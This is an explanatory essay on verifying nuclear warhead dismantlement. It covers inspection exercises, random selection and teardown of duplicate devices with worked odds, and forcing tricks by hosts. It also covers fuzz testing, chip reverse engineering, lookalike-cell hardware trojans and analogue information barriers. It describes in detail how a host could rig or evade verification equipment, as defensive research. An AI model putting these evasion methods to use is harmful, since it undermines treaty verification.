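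The next day, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm that the dismantlement had taken place without diversion. After reviewing the video, they could not rule out that a host leaning over the open container had added or removed something. No one had checked the cart beneath it for radioactive material, either. The hosts were confident that nothing had gone missing and asked for the treaty's commission to review the incident.

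The pandemic had prevented the teams from meeting beforehand, and several players were new to verification, so the result doesn't prove that this kind of inspection is impossible. But equipment will also fail in real inspections, and in this case a faulty terminal and a frozen camera were enough to turn a misunderstanding into a result the inspectors could not accept.

### Whose equipment the others trust

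A larger group can bring more expertise to a device. NTI quotes a participant in the partnership who argued that nuclear-armed countries have specific expertise in verification but no monopoly on it. More examiners should also be more likely to find a hidden function. Suppose each of five national teams has a 20% chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one team finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The benefit is much smaller if all five use the same methods or rely on the same expert.

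Having several inspecting states also makes collusion harder. A host that persuades one government to supply a rigged detector must still hide the rigging from the others. But this protection works only when the others are present, and at Jülich one or two people sometimes had to act for the whole team. Two inspectors were watching when the camera froze, but their colleagues did not want to rely entirely on their word, because somebody might have distracted, coerced or bribed them. A multinational team needs evidence that its members can check for themselves, as well as evidence from the host.

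Adding members also makes it harder to protect secrets. Plant describes Field Test 34, an American study from the 1960s, which concluded that inspectors would almost certainly need to learn something about a weapon's design to be confident they were watching a real dismantlement. Two nuclear-armed allies can arrange to share that information. A mixed team could let only its nuclear-armed members see the data, but the other members would then have to trust them about the result.

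The choice of supplier depends on who is being inspected. If a mixed team used TRIS on an American warhead, its non-American members would be relying on a device from the host's own laboratory. If the team used TRIS on a Russian warhead, Russia would have to worry that the device might leak secrets to the United States. Equipment from a third country would ease both concerns if that country had the expertise and no close ties to either side. Thirty states could hardly all design and authenticate the equipment together, as the three parties to the Trilateral Initiative had planned. Most would have to choose experts to act for them, and their trust in the equipment would depend on their trust in those experts.

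Some supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would avoid measuring warheads altogether. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) summarises a January 2025 report by the leaders of a working group under that treaty. They argued that the International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor a disarming state's fissile material and production facilities without access to sensitive weapon information. Many states could then take part without learning how a warhead works. This approach suits a state that is giving up all its weapons. It would be much less useful for a treaty that left Ipindovia with 500 warheads, because inspectors could not monitor the material inside them.

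### Research or display

In 2007, the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted the United Kingdom to be a "disarmament laboratory". Plant asks whether it became one or merely a laboratory for disarmament diplomacy. Britain's warhead reductions had gone unverified. The country was comfortable discussing verified warhead dismantlement, which was very unlikely to happen soon, but became less comfortable when the research began to resemble a real commitment. In 2016, for example, the Quad planned to produce a "model verification protocol", but by 2018 it promised only "model verification strategies". Plant suspects that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with this wording.

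British spending also suggests that verification research is a low priority. Plant estimates the research budget at £2–3 million a year, while the nuclear weapons programme was to cost over £40 billion in a decade. Over the same period, the research budget would be less than 0.1% of the programme's cost, although Plant's text says less than 0.01%, apparently by mistake. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reports that the US nuclear weapons agency described LETTERPRESS as one of many planned exercises. Plant, however, thought its cost made a repeat unlikely.

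States without nuclear weapons can also gain prestige from this research. The Belgian Foreign Ministry presents the American invitation to join the partnership as recognition of Belgium's nuclear expertise and its credibility on disarmament.

Plant does not accept that display is the whole explanation. Britain gave its technical exchanges with China and Sweden little or no publicity, which would be odd if it only wanted diplomatic credit. The participants also learned from the work. One senior Swede told Plant they had "learned more in that two weeks" at LETTERPRESS than in any other two. The second NuDiVe exercise also counts against the charge, because France and Germany paid for and published a detailed account of an inspection that failed. The criticism is more persuasive on equipment. Declaring a device authenticated is a reasonable shortcut in an exercise about procedures, but repeated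 exercises like this can make multilateral verification look closer to ready than it is.

The partnership continued to refine its papers on confidence in verification at a meeting in Oslo in June 2025, and it planned to begin a fourth phase in early 2026. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 170 to 2 to set up a separate group of 21 scientific and technical experts. Russia and the United States, which own most of the world's nuclear warheads, voted against. The group will meet between January 2027 and September 2029, and its programme includes the dismantlement of warheads and the conversion of nuclear material with classified characteristics.

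## Choosing devices at random and taking the duplicates apart

At Jülich, the two teams declared some of their equipment authenticated without checking it. In a real inspection, someone would have to authenticate it, and the host and the inspector would each want to be the last to examine the device alone. MacArthur and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2012. The parties make several identical copies of the device, and the host examines all of them in private. The inspector then picks one copy for the measurement and takes at least one other home to disassemble. Both sides can examine copies in private, but the inspector never privately examines the copy that measures the warhead.

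### The six steps

| Step | What happens | Whose worry it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint development | The parties design the device together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep a reference copy | Both: neither can include a part the other does not understand |
| 2. Certification | The host examines several copies | The host's, that a copy might leak |
| 3. Random selection | The inspector chooses one copy to use and one or more to take home; the rest go into storage under both sides' seals | The inspector's, that the host altered copies during step 2 |
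| 4. Off-site examination | The inspector compares the copies it took with the agreed design, by any method it likes | The inspector's, that the copies contain something extra |
| 5. Functional testing | The parties test the chosen copy together at the host's site | Mainly the inspector's, that the copy does not work properly |
| 6. Use | The chosen copy measures the declared item | |

From certification until the measurement, the host has to guard the copy that will be used, which is fairly easy in its own building. The inspector has to guard that copy too, but only from the moment of selection. It must also guard the copies it takes home until they reach its laboratory. The inspector does not need to guard anything before the selection, because the host does not yet know which copy will measure the warhead and which will be examined under a microscope, even if it has been alone with them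 for a month.

Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Questions*, assume that equipment that has recorded classified information will not leave the host's country or be analyzed by the inspector. The inspector can therefore take apart only copies that have never measured a secret item.

Kouzes and Fuller called random selection perhaps the most powerful authentication tool. The Los Alamos scientists who studied it more closely were less enthusiastic. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (2010), MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues complain that people often treat it as a panacea. In their view, it changes the authentication problem without solving it. The inspector gains time and the use of its own laboratory, but has to prove that two machines in different places have both remained unchanged. This is hardest when the machine is large and stands in a host facility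 many miles from the border. The 2010 UK–Norway exercise suggests that it can also be hard with small items, since both teams lost sight of a bag of seals.

The same paper recommends building the device from modules and selecting modules instead of whole machines, because spare modules are cheaper to make and easier to ship than spare machines. Its example is a neutron detector made of six plastic slabs, with a germanium gamma-ray detector underneath. A module's size matters more than its complexity, because an inspector with enough time can work through a complicated part at home. But modules shouldn't be too small, or the inspector may lose track of them.

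### Working out the odds

Suppose the host has secretly altered two of ten copies, and the inspector chooses one at random to use and three others to tear down. The chance that the copy in use is altered is 2 in 10. If it is, one of the nine remaining copies is also altered. There are 84 ways to choose three copies from nine, and 56 of them miss the altered one. The host therefore has about a 13% chance (0.2 × 56/84) of getting an altered copy into use without being caught.

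The inspector finds an alteration unless all three copies it tears down are among the eight clean ones. That happens in 56 of 120 possible choices, so the chance of catching the host is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. In a third of cases, both altered copies sit in storage and have no effect.

In general, with *n* copies, *a* of them altered and *t* torn down, the host succeeds with probability

(*a*/*n*) × C(*n* − *a*, *t*) ÷ C(*n* − 1, *t*),

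where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* things from *x*. For ten copies, the chances of success and of getting caught are:

| Copies altered | One torn down | Three torn down | Six torn down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% success, 10.0% caught | 10.0% success, 30.0% caught | 10.0% success, 60.0% caught |
| 2 | 17.8% success, 20.0% caught | 13.3% success, 53.3% caught | 6.7% success, 86.7% caught |
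| 3 | 23.3% success, 30.0% caught | 12.5% success, 70.8% caught | 2.5% success, 96.7% caught |
| 5 | 27.8% success, 50.0% caught | 6.0% success, 91.7% caught | 0% success, 100% caught |

If the inspector tears down only one copy, a host willing to risk getting caught does best by altering half the copies. If the inspector tears down six, the host does best by altering just one. As the top row shows, a host that alters one copy succeeds 10% of the time however many copies the inspector destroys, because the inspector can't tear down the altered copy when it is the one in use. Only making more copies lowers that figure. With 20 copies, it would be 5%.

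More teardowns still help, because they make the host more likely to be caught when its altered copy isn't selected for use. Suppose a host alters one copy in ten at each of ten separate selections, with three teardowns each time. On average it succeeds once, but its chance of never getting caught is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. That would deter most governments, provided there are ten selections. If the parties select a device once and then use it on a hundred warheads, the host needs to succeed only once. Frequent selection is safer, but each round uses up more copies, and Kouzes and Fuller note that the parties must buy enough of them at the start.

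The calculation is more complicated for modules. Suppose the parties make twelve of the neutron slabs, use six and tear down three. A single altered slab then has a 50% chance of being in use and only a 25% chance of being torn down. If one slab can change the answer, the host has much better odds than it had with whole machines. The designers would have to make sure that one slab can't change the answer, for example by comparing the slabs' counts with one another.

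The inspector would find any alteration in its own laboratory, with no one from the host present, so the host could claim that the inspector put it there. Inviting the host to watch the teardown would weaken that claim. So would opening some of the jointly sealed spares together, although these may all be unaltered if the host changed only one or two copies.

### When the choice is not random

The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses freely and that the chosen copy is the one that goes into the machine. Hauck and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Their paper came out of a workshop at Los Alamos in May 2010, where an organisational psychologist, Todd Conklin, compared the host to a stage magician.

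Magicians can arrange a set of objects so that people tend to pick a particular one and afterwards invent reasons for their choice. A host could use this trick, called forcing, on inspectors through ordinary-looking constraints such as a tight schedule or limited power sockets. In one of the paper's examples, inspectors in a hurry may take the two components with the longest power cords. A host could also swap a component while inspectors are distracted, since people are bad at noticing a change when they are attending to something else, and worse when they don't expect one. A fire alarm, a medical emergency or a birthday cake might give the host enough time. This evidence comes from psychology experiments and studies of magic. The paper does not report a test on inspectors, so it is unknown how often these tricks would work in a guarded room.

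Suppose the host alters one copy in ten and, by forcing, gets the inspector to choose it for the measurement half the time. The host's chance of success then rises from 10% to 50%, and its chance of getting caught falls from 30% to about 17%.

Hauck and colleagues suggest that inspectors decide as a group, use dice or a random number generator, and seal each component as soon as they select it. Inspectors should also pick all the copies they need before deciding which one to use and which to test. If the inspector picks four copies and then rolls dice to decide which goes into use, a host that has forced its altered copy into the group has only a 25% chance of that copy being used and a 75% chance of it going to the laboratory. The two sides can easily agree to use dice here, because the host has already certified every copy and has no legitimate reason to care which one the inspector uses.

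Random selection and dismantling the duplicates do not help if the host alters the device after the selection. The inspector then depends entirely on its seals and its own observation.

### Faults that every copy shares

Random selection works by making some copies differ from others in ways the host can't control, so it doesn't help with a fault that all ten share. A weakness in the joint design will be in every copy, and every copy will still match the drawings. The inspector can find it only by understanding the design well enough, which is why the first step is needed.

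If a tainted supplier adds a hidden function to a part, every copy contains it, so comparing the copies with one another reveals nothing, though comparing them with the design might. Every teardown examines an altered device, so detection depends on how good the teardowns are. If each has an independent 50% chance of finding the alteration, the host escapes detection after three teardowns 12.5% of the time. If the chance is only 20%, the host escapes detection 51% of the time, and the device in use is certain to be altered because every copy is. These figures probably overstate the inspector's chances, since a laboratory that misses the alteration in one copy is likely to miss it in the next.

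Kouzes and Fuller suggest anonymously buying a copy of any widely sold software the device uses and comparing it with the installed copy. A supplier that does not know which customer to target would have to tamper with every copy it sells, and other buyers might notice.

### Testing without taking the device apart

The fifth step, functional testing, is the only one in which the inspector directly learns something about the copy that will measure the warhead. Such tests can't rule out a hidden switch, and the 2012 proposal also describes a practical difficulty. The obvious test is to measure a source whose identity is not available to the device or its designers, but the sources are several kilograms of plutonium or uranium in the host's building. MacArthur and his co-authors found it hard to imagine how anyone could put one into the machine without the host knowing which it was. They also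 knew of no comprehensive study of the tests a host might allow. Hauck and colleagues raise the idea of encoding each result so that neither side immediately knows the outcome, which would make it harder for the host to judge what signal to fake.

In 2024, Vavrek and colleagues adapted a more thorough test, differential fuzz testing, from software engineering. Fuzz testing feeds a program random inputs to see whether it malfunctions. In differential fuzz testing, the tester gives the same random inputs to two versions of a system and compares the outputs. Here the two versions are the inspector's equipment before and after the host has had it.

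The inspector first runs a long series of measurements on a known source, changing the settings at random each time and keeping them secret. The host then takes the equipment for certification, and the parties measure the warhead. When the inspector gets the equipment back, it repeats the series with the same settings. Radioactive decay is random, so even an unaltered detector won't give identical spectra. The test therefore uses a reduced chi-square, as TRIS does, but averages over 1,024 energy channels and takes the sum of the two counts in each channel as the expected variance. An average near 1 means that the spectra differ about as much as chance would produce. Counts of 100 and 110 in one channel contribute 0.5 to the average, while 1,000 and 1,100 contribute 4.8, so the same 10% excess is much easier to detect with a stronger source or a longer measurement.

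The team tried this on a sodium iodide detector connected to a small computer, taking 100 measurements of a caesium-137 source, each lasting 30 seconds. They attacked their own system in two ways, both of which replaced routines in a widely used mathematical library. Neither attack changed the measurement program, so a digest of that program would still have matched.

One was the clock-triggered attack described earlier, which duplicates 10% of the gamma rays. The inspector's random settings included the time of day, spread over three hours that included the inspection hour. All 100 comparisons on the clean system stayed below the alarm threshold of 2, while 38 on the rigged system exceeded it, close to the expected one-third.

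The other attack added or removed gamma rays whenever the total differed from what the host wanted the inspector to see. The inspector's changes to the detector settings also shifted the total, so the malicious code kept altering measurements that needed no correction, and 70 of 100 comparisons raised an alarm. But this time the team had to set the threshold at 4, probably because the detector's response had drifted between the two series. Even with that threshold, the first comparison on the clean system gave a false alarm.

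These are good results against attacks whose triggers the test was likely to hit, but a narrower trigger would be harder to find. If the malicious code ran for only one minute of the three hours, 100 random times would have about a 43% chance of including that minute. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that code that acted only when it detected plutonium would never run during a test with caesium. They suggest testing with plutonium or uranium standards, but that would bring back the practical difficulties of functional testing.

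The method also fits badly with an information barrier. It needs settings to vary and detailed output to compare, but a barrier typically releases one to six bits, and the designers of TRIS deliberately left the user very little to adjust. The method works best if the inspector gets the equipment back after the measurement, which a host is very unlikely to allow if the equipment has recorded a secret spectrum. The inspector could instead run the second series just before the measurement. If the parties have several copies of the equipment, the inspector could run different series on different copies at the same time to cover more settings.

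### Taking a modern chip apart

The odds in the table assume that a teardown always finds an alteration. This is a fair approximation for a circuit board with large parts, but not for a modern processor.

In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on working out a circuit from the finished hardware. To do this with a chip, a laboratory usually dissolves the plastic package in acid and cuts through one sample to measure the layers' thickness. It then etches or polishes away the layers of other samples one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope. Software has to join the images, each of which covers only a tiny area, align the layers, and identify the transistors and wires. The result is a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A person or another program must then work out what the gates do.

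The largest chips have many billions of transistors. A speck of dust can hide some of them, and polishing slightly too far destroys a layer, so the laboratory needs several samples of the same chip. It also needs skilled operators and, for advanced chips, a cleanroom and microscopes that few institutions can afford.

Published research is well behind the industry. Most papers that name a manufacturing process cover generations introduced between 1999 and 2010, the most advanced of which is called 28 nanometres. Only four cover 22 nanometres or below, where manufacturers switched to three-dimensional transistors. Karadağ and colleagues conclude from the open literature that nobody can properly verify current generations, though a government laboratory may be able to do more. But an inspector that relies on secret methods will have trouble convincing anyone else of what it found.

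An inspector with the design files has an easier job, because it can compare the images with the files directly and skip reconstructing the netlist. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* (2023) describes the best-known trial. The researchers had four chips, ranging from 90 to 28 nanometres, and the files used to make them. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one of them made 40 small changes to the files, and his colleagues looked for places where the chips and files differed. They found 37 of the changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

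Their software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that designers use to build logic. That rate is low, about one in 3,000, but on a chip with a billion cells it would produce over 300,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check them. Taking the pictures also takes time, since the image of the 65-nanometre chip alone consists of 4,225 microscope images.

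The Bochum team hoped that better pictures would catch the changes it had missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images and found that some cells with different functions look practically identical from the back of the chip, a problem that sharper pictures of the same kind may not fix. They averaged many examples of each cell to remove the noise, then compared cells of the same width that do different things. All four sets of cells contained lookalike pairs, most of them logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The 28-nanometre set had markedly more such pairs than the others.

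To show what this allows, they designed a backdoor that gives ordinary software on a small open-source processor privileges it should not have. The design swaps cells for their lookalikes, so an inspector with these images would see nothing wrong. Their comparison method did catch all 40 original changes, including the three the earlier software had missed, because none of those swaps used a perfect lookalike.

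Special microscopy can reveal differences in doping, the impurities that determine how each piece of silicon conducts, and this might tell some of the pairs apart. Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip, so they prefer to design chips without cells that have a lookalike. Parties that develop a device together could agree to this rule, but it would not be enough against a host that controls the factory. Dorschel and colleagues consider only attackers who swap one standard cell for another, and say that no practical defence exists against an attacker with almost unlimited control of manufacturing.

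Ideally, inspectors would examine every chip without destroying any. X-ray tomography can do this in principle, but so far it needs a particle accelerator as a light source, and infrared imaging has limited resolution. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online forum thread, mentions combining infrared imaging with scan chains, the test circuits through which engineers set and read a chip's internal state. This combination is still a research idea that inspectors can't use yet.

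### What a destroyed chip reveals about the others

A factory prints many chips from the same set of masks, so a change to the masks appears in all of them. If the inspector takes apart one chip and is sure it is clean, it has learned a lot about the others from those masks. A few careful teardowns are therefore enough to check for this kind of alteration.

The host could instead have a small batch made from altered masks and mix it in with the rest, or replace the silicon inside some packages. The inspector would then have to rely on sampling again. If a fraction *p* of a large stock is altered, *k* random teardowns find at least one altered chip with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 1% alteration rate, the inspector would have to destroy about 300 chips, and for a rate of 0.1% about 3,000. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the stock, so a data centre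 with 100,000 chips would lose only 0.3% of them in a sample of 300, but the laboratory must examine all 300 properly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for random audits of computing records, where checks destroy nothing.

Whether 1% is tolerable depends on what the altered chips can do. If each one only hides its own work, the host gains hidden use of 1% of its computing power. But if a single altered chip can make a verification device show a green light instead of a red one, the inspector needs to know whether the chip in that device was altered, and examining a sample of other chips of the same kind gives only a probability that it was.

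*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the broadest recent assessment. It follows possible attacks on a chip from design through manufacturing, reviews the countermeasures, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey to support a design that needs no jointly trusted processor, and they highlight three of the attacks it covers: malicious design blocks bought from another company, changes to the doping, and swapping the silicon inside the package. A software update cannot repair any of these once the chip is in use.

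Teardown is poor at detecting the three kinds of tampering. A malicious block already in the agreed design will match that design. A change in doping may not show up in ordinary microscope images. Swapped silicon should be visible, but only if the inspector happens to choose a package that contains it.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend layers of protection, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most damage. They also want neutral authorities to do some of the verification, and ways to share data without exposing companies' secrets. Concentrating on a few critical chips makes sense because it limits how many need a slow and expensive examination. A neutral authority could also settle the argument over who planted an alteration found in a laboratory. But both sides would have to trust its staff and its microscopes, and if it examines only samples, it can give only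 a probability that the chip in use is unaltered.

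## Simple, analogue and divided electronics

Taking duplicates apart helps only if the laboratory can recognise an alteration, and with a modern chip it often can't. Engineers have therefore tried building the device from parts that are large and few enough to examine completely. They have also tried dividing the device between the host and the inspector so that neither has to trust every part.

### Rules for equipment that can be inspected

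In 2001, Geelhood and colleagues drew up design rules for the equipment that Russia was to build for its plutonium store at Mayak. The equipment should contain nothing it does not need and nothing that its documents do not explain. The main rules were:

| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Fit no more memory than the program needs | Unexamined code or stored data in the unused part |
| Ground all unused connections | A trigger signal entering through them |
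| Declare all memory that keeps its contents without power, and check or overwrite it at switch-on and switch-off | Secret data or altered code surviving between measurements |
| Use a minimal operating system or none | Changes hidden in code too large to check |
| Keep the program on a write-once memory chip | Changes after installation |
| Supply the source code and compiler, so that the inspector can rebuild the program and get an identical copy | Functions missing from the documents |
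| Use printed circuit boards, not hand wiring | Connections that take too long to trace during an inspection |

Even the permitted controls need checking. A hidden switch could respond to how long an operator holds down a button, or to the bar code or weight of a canister.

The ban on unexplained parts rules out many commercial instruments. For example, the analysers that sort detector pulses into a spectrum often contain their own processors, whose code the manufacturer keeps secret. Geelhood and colleagues preferred an analyser with no processor. They warned that buying software without its source code saves a little money at first but makes authentication far more expensive.

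Designers have found it hard to keep equipment this simple. Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001), in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, describe an American prototype from the early 1990s that had a single digital circuit board, custom-designed for limited functions. The system shown to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000 had five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, list these systems and conclude that designers in most projects valued simplicity but did not achieve it. Commercial equipment has since become less suitable, because much of it now includes wireless data transfer and smartphone interfaces, as Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) note in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for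 Arms Control Treaty Verification*.

### A warhead instrument built around an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran many early home computers and game consoles. It has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Its manufacturing process worked at a scale of about 8 micrometres, 160 times the size of the 50-nanometre features that Kowitt and colleagues consider impossible to check fully.

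They give two reasons to trust such a chip. It has so little computing power that hiding an extra function in it would be extremely difficult. It was also made before anyone planned to use it this way, so its makers are very unlikely to have built in a weakness that would defeat a warhead instrument designed forty years later. Enthusiasts have also photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors, so an inspector does not have to rely on the host's drawings.

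The instrument uses an Apple IIe computer with two added cards, one to power a sodium iodide detector and one to read it. Each gamma ray produces a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. The second card holds the peak of the pulse and converts it into one of 256 channel numbers, and the computer adds one to the count for that channel. This takes about 50 microseconds, during which the instrument can't record another gamma ray. Thorium welding rods around the detector supply gamma rays of a known energy, which the program uses to correct the scale.

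After 262,144 gamma rays, which should take two to three minutes with a warhead, the program merges the channels into 12 energy bands. It then compares the count in each band, *M*, with the template's count, *T*, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*.

If the template has 20,000 counts in one band and the item has 21,000, that band contributes 1,000² ÷ 20,000 = 50. Kütt and Glaser provisionally set the pass mark at 100, so two such bands would make the item fail. They measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured the pair 150 times. The two sets of results were clearly separate.

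The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for one person to read. But the host could replace it after the inspector has read it. The prototype loads its program from a floppy disk, which is much easier to change than a write-once chip.

The argument from age also applies only to the processor. Kütt and Glaser designed the two cards for this instrument, so a host that supplied them would know exactly what to rig. Even the processor may not be old, because factories still make the 6502 and a host could put a much more powerful modern circuit in an identical package. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for ways to confirm a chip's age or compare it with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope. The comparison should be far easier than with a modern chip.

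A dishonest inspector would be most interested in the memory. The prototype can save spectra on the floppy disk, a laboratory feature that a host would have to remove. To store the secret template, Kütt and Glaser are considering punched cards, which have no hidden electronics, but the host would have to keep the inspector from ever seeing the holes.

### Counting neutrons without a computer

The analogue barrier that Kowitt and colleagues built has no processor or software. It identifies uranium by the energies of the neutrons that the uranium absorbs. Each isotope strongly absorbs neutrons at particular energies, called resonances. A generator fires 5,000 short bursts of neutrons per second. Plastic slows the neutrons to a range of energies, and they travel through the item towards a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy.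 In this set-up, neutrons at one uranium-235 resonance arrive about 56 microseconds after the burst.

A digital instrument would time every neutron and record a full spectrum. The analogue circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within an agreed window:

1. **Clock.** When the burst ends, a capacitor starts charging at a constant rate, so its voltage measures the time since the burst. If the voltage rose by 0.05 volts per microsecond, it would reach 2.7 volts after 54 microseconds and 2.9 volts after 58.
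2. **Window.** Two comparators, circuits that switch when the voltage passes a set level, mark the start and end of the window. The operator sets the levels by turning adjustable resistors, which fix the times to within 10 nanoseconds.
3. **Gate.** Outside the window, a transistor diverts the detector's pulses to ground. Inside it, an amplifier passes them on. The 15 components that handle raw pulses are all in this part of the circuit.
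4. **Filter.** Neutrons produce pulses within a known range of heights in the detector. The circuit ignores all others, which removes most of the gamma rays.
5. **Counter.** Each remaining pulse adds one to a total that a row of 16 lights displays in binary. The operator times the run with a stopwatch.

The team tested the circuit at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A foil of highly enriched uranium, 91.7% uranium-235, represented a genuine weapon component, and a plate of depleted uranium represented a hoax. Counting one window would not have been enough, because a host could replace the uranium-235 with something that absorbs neutrons of all energies. The team therefore counted a second window, where neither uranium isotope has a resonance, and divided the first rate by the second. The results from the last day were:

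| Target | 54–58 microseconds | 95–105 microseconds | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 2,321 counts in 4,424 seconds | 3,713 counts in 2,645 seconds | 0.374 |
| Depleted uranium | 1,383 counts in 2,207 seconds | 2,918 counts in 2,243 seconds | 0.482 |

With earlier runs included, the ratio was 0.372 ± 0.008 for enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium. The difference is about six standard deviations, so the hoax failed.

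The counts still carry some information, because the ratio falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam increases. The team therefore placed a sheet of partly enriched uranium in the beam. In an inspection, the sheet's thickness would be secret, so the inspector could compare two items without working out what either contained. This idea comes from zero-knowledge measurements.

### What could still go wrong with the analogue barrier

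Fully enriched and depleted uranium are about as different as two uranium samples can be. If a host removed a smaller share of the uranium-235, and the ratio moved only a tenth of the way towards the hoax's value, the difference would be 0.011, or about 0.6 standard deviations at the precision of this test. Detecting it at three standard deviations would take about 24 times as much counting. The team has also not yet tested the circuit on plutonium, or on a fake that has the right material in the wrong shape.

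The neutron generator also caused problems. On one day, count rates for the same set-up varied by more than 15%, and the difference between the two kinds of uranium shrank to about three standard deviations. The team left that day out of its main result. Because the operator counts the two windows one after the other, a host who controls the generator could cheat by changing its output between counts. Reducing the output by 23% during the first count would lower the depleted uranium's ratio from 0.482 to 0.371, which would let the hoax pass. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that future versions count both windows at once, which would prevent this.

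A host could also tamper with the detector, its power supply or the cables, none of which the study tries to authenticate. A circuit hidden in any of them could remove some pulses before they reached the barrier. The barrier would count the remaining pulses correctly, but the data would already be false.

The adjustable resistors are a risk for the host. The circuit never records a spectrum, but someone who moves the window between runs can build one up point by point. The team did this with a tungsten plate to show that the circuit could trace the shape of a resonance. With a warhead in the beam, an inspector who could change the settings unnoticed might learn much more than the agreed counts. The host would need to check and seal the settings as well as the components.

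Kowitt and colleagues also describe a way to protect the host from rigged equipment. The inspector supplies *n* copies, and the host takes apart all but two, which the parties then use interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that a malicious change escapes notice at 2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies. This assumes that the inspector has altered two copies and needs both to survive. If the inspector needed only one altered copy, it would escape notice with probability 2 ÷ *n*, or 20% with ten copies. Each teardown is more reliable than that of a modern chip, because a laboratory can test every resistor and transistor.

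### Keeping the trigger out

Sandia's Trusted Processor, the shielded computer in TRIS and TRADS, was a step towards dividing the device, because it separated the part that handles secrets from the part that communicates with the user. VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, evaluated it and began designing its own. In *Trusted Processor*, Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) set four requirements for such a device. It must not leak secrets, nobody must be able to distort its result, both sides must be able to understand the device, and it must match an agreed reference exactly.

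VNIITF followed many of the usual rules for simplicity, such as using circuit boards with only two layers so that every connection is visible. But its designers assumed that any chip might contain a "shadow processor", a hidden circuit that monitors the program and changes its result. Because no document could rule this out, they concentrated on preventing anyone from activating it. A metal housing blocks outside signals, and detectors inside it reset the processor and erase its data if they pick up a signal. The designers rejected jamming because a device that transmits noise would arouse suspicion. The result appears after a fixed time, so the delay reveals nothing about the item.

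The shielding protects the host well, since it also stops signals from leaving, but it protects the inspector less well because the device has to admit the radiation it measures. A host could design the shadow processor to respond to radiation that the shielding would not block, such as gamma rays from a small additional source placed in the container, or even the warhead's own spectrum.

### The host's hardware and the inspector's program

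Polack and colleagues proposed dividing the instrument into modules, with data flowing in only one direction. Simple circuits would sort the detector's pulses into a few energy bands before any data reached the processor. A rigged processor could still give a false answer, but it could not change how the detector worked and would have less secret data to leak. The host and the inspector could supply alternate modules, so that each controlled what went into and came out of the other's. Under Brotz's definition of supply, however, an inspector's module would count as host-provided as soon as the host had sole control of it.

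A later Sandia design divides the processor itself. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supply the firmware, the program that controls it. Each party also brings its own unit for communicating with this hardware and reading the result. The host knows that the inspector did not build a transmitter into the hardware, and the inspector knows what calculation the hardware is supposed to perform. The online post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* has a similar aim for AI data centres.

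*Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes an information barrier that uses a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic circuits the user configures after manufacture. The team chose this chip because it has fewer unnecessary functions than a microprocessor and can be reprogrammed for different detectors.

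A dishonest host could supply hardware that accepts the inspector's firmware but does not follow it. The hardware could alter the detector data before the firmware received them, or replace a "fail" with a "pass" afterwards. Separate units would not reveal this, because both would receive the same false answer. Asking the hardware to confirm which firmware it is running would not reveal it either. Tolk (2007), in *Cryptography for Information Barriers*, points out that a compromised computer can display the digest the inspector expects. His solution, a digest that depends on a secret key, resembles the software check in TRIS, and rigged hardware could defeat it in the same way, by using a clean copy of the firmware.

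A dishonest inspector could write firmware that runs a different test from the agreed one. If the agreed test is for more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, and the firmware instead tests for more than 4 kilograms, every result would reveal something about the warhead that the host had not agreed to disclose, even without a transmitter. The host therefore has to understand the program as well as the hardware, but the more it knows about the program, the more easily it can design hardware to defeat the program.

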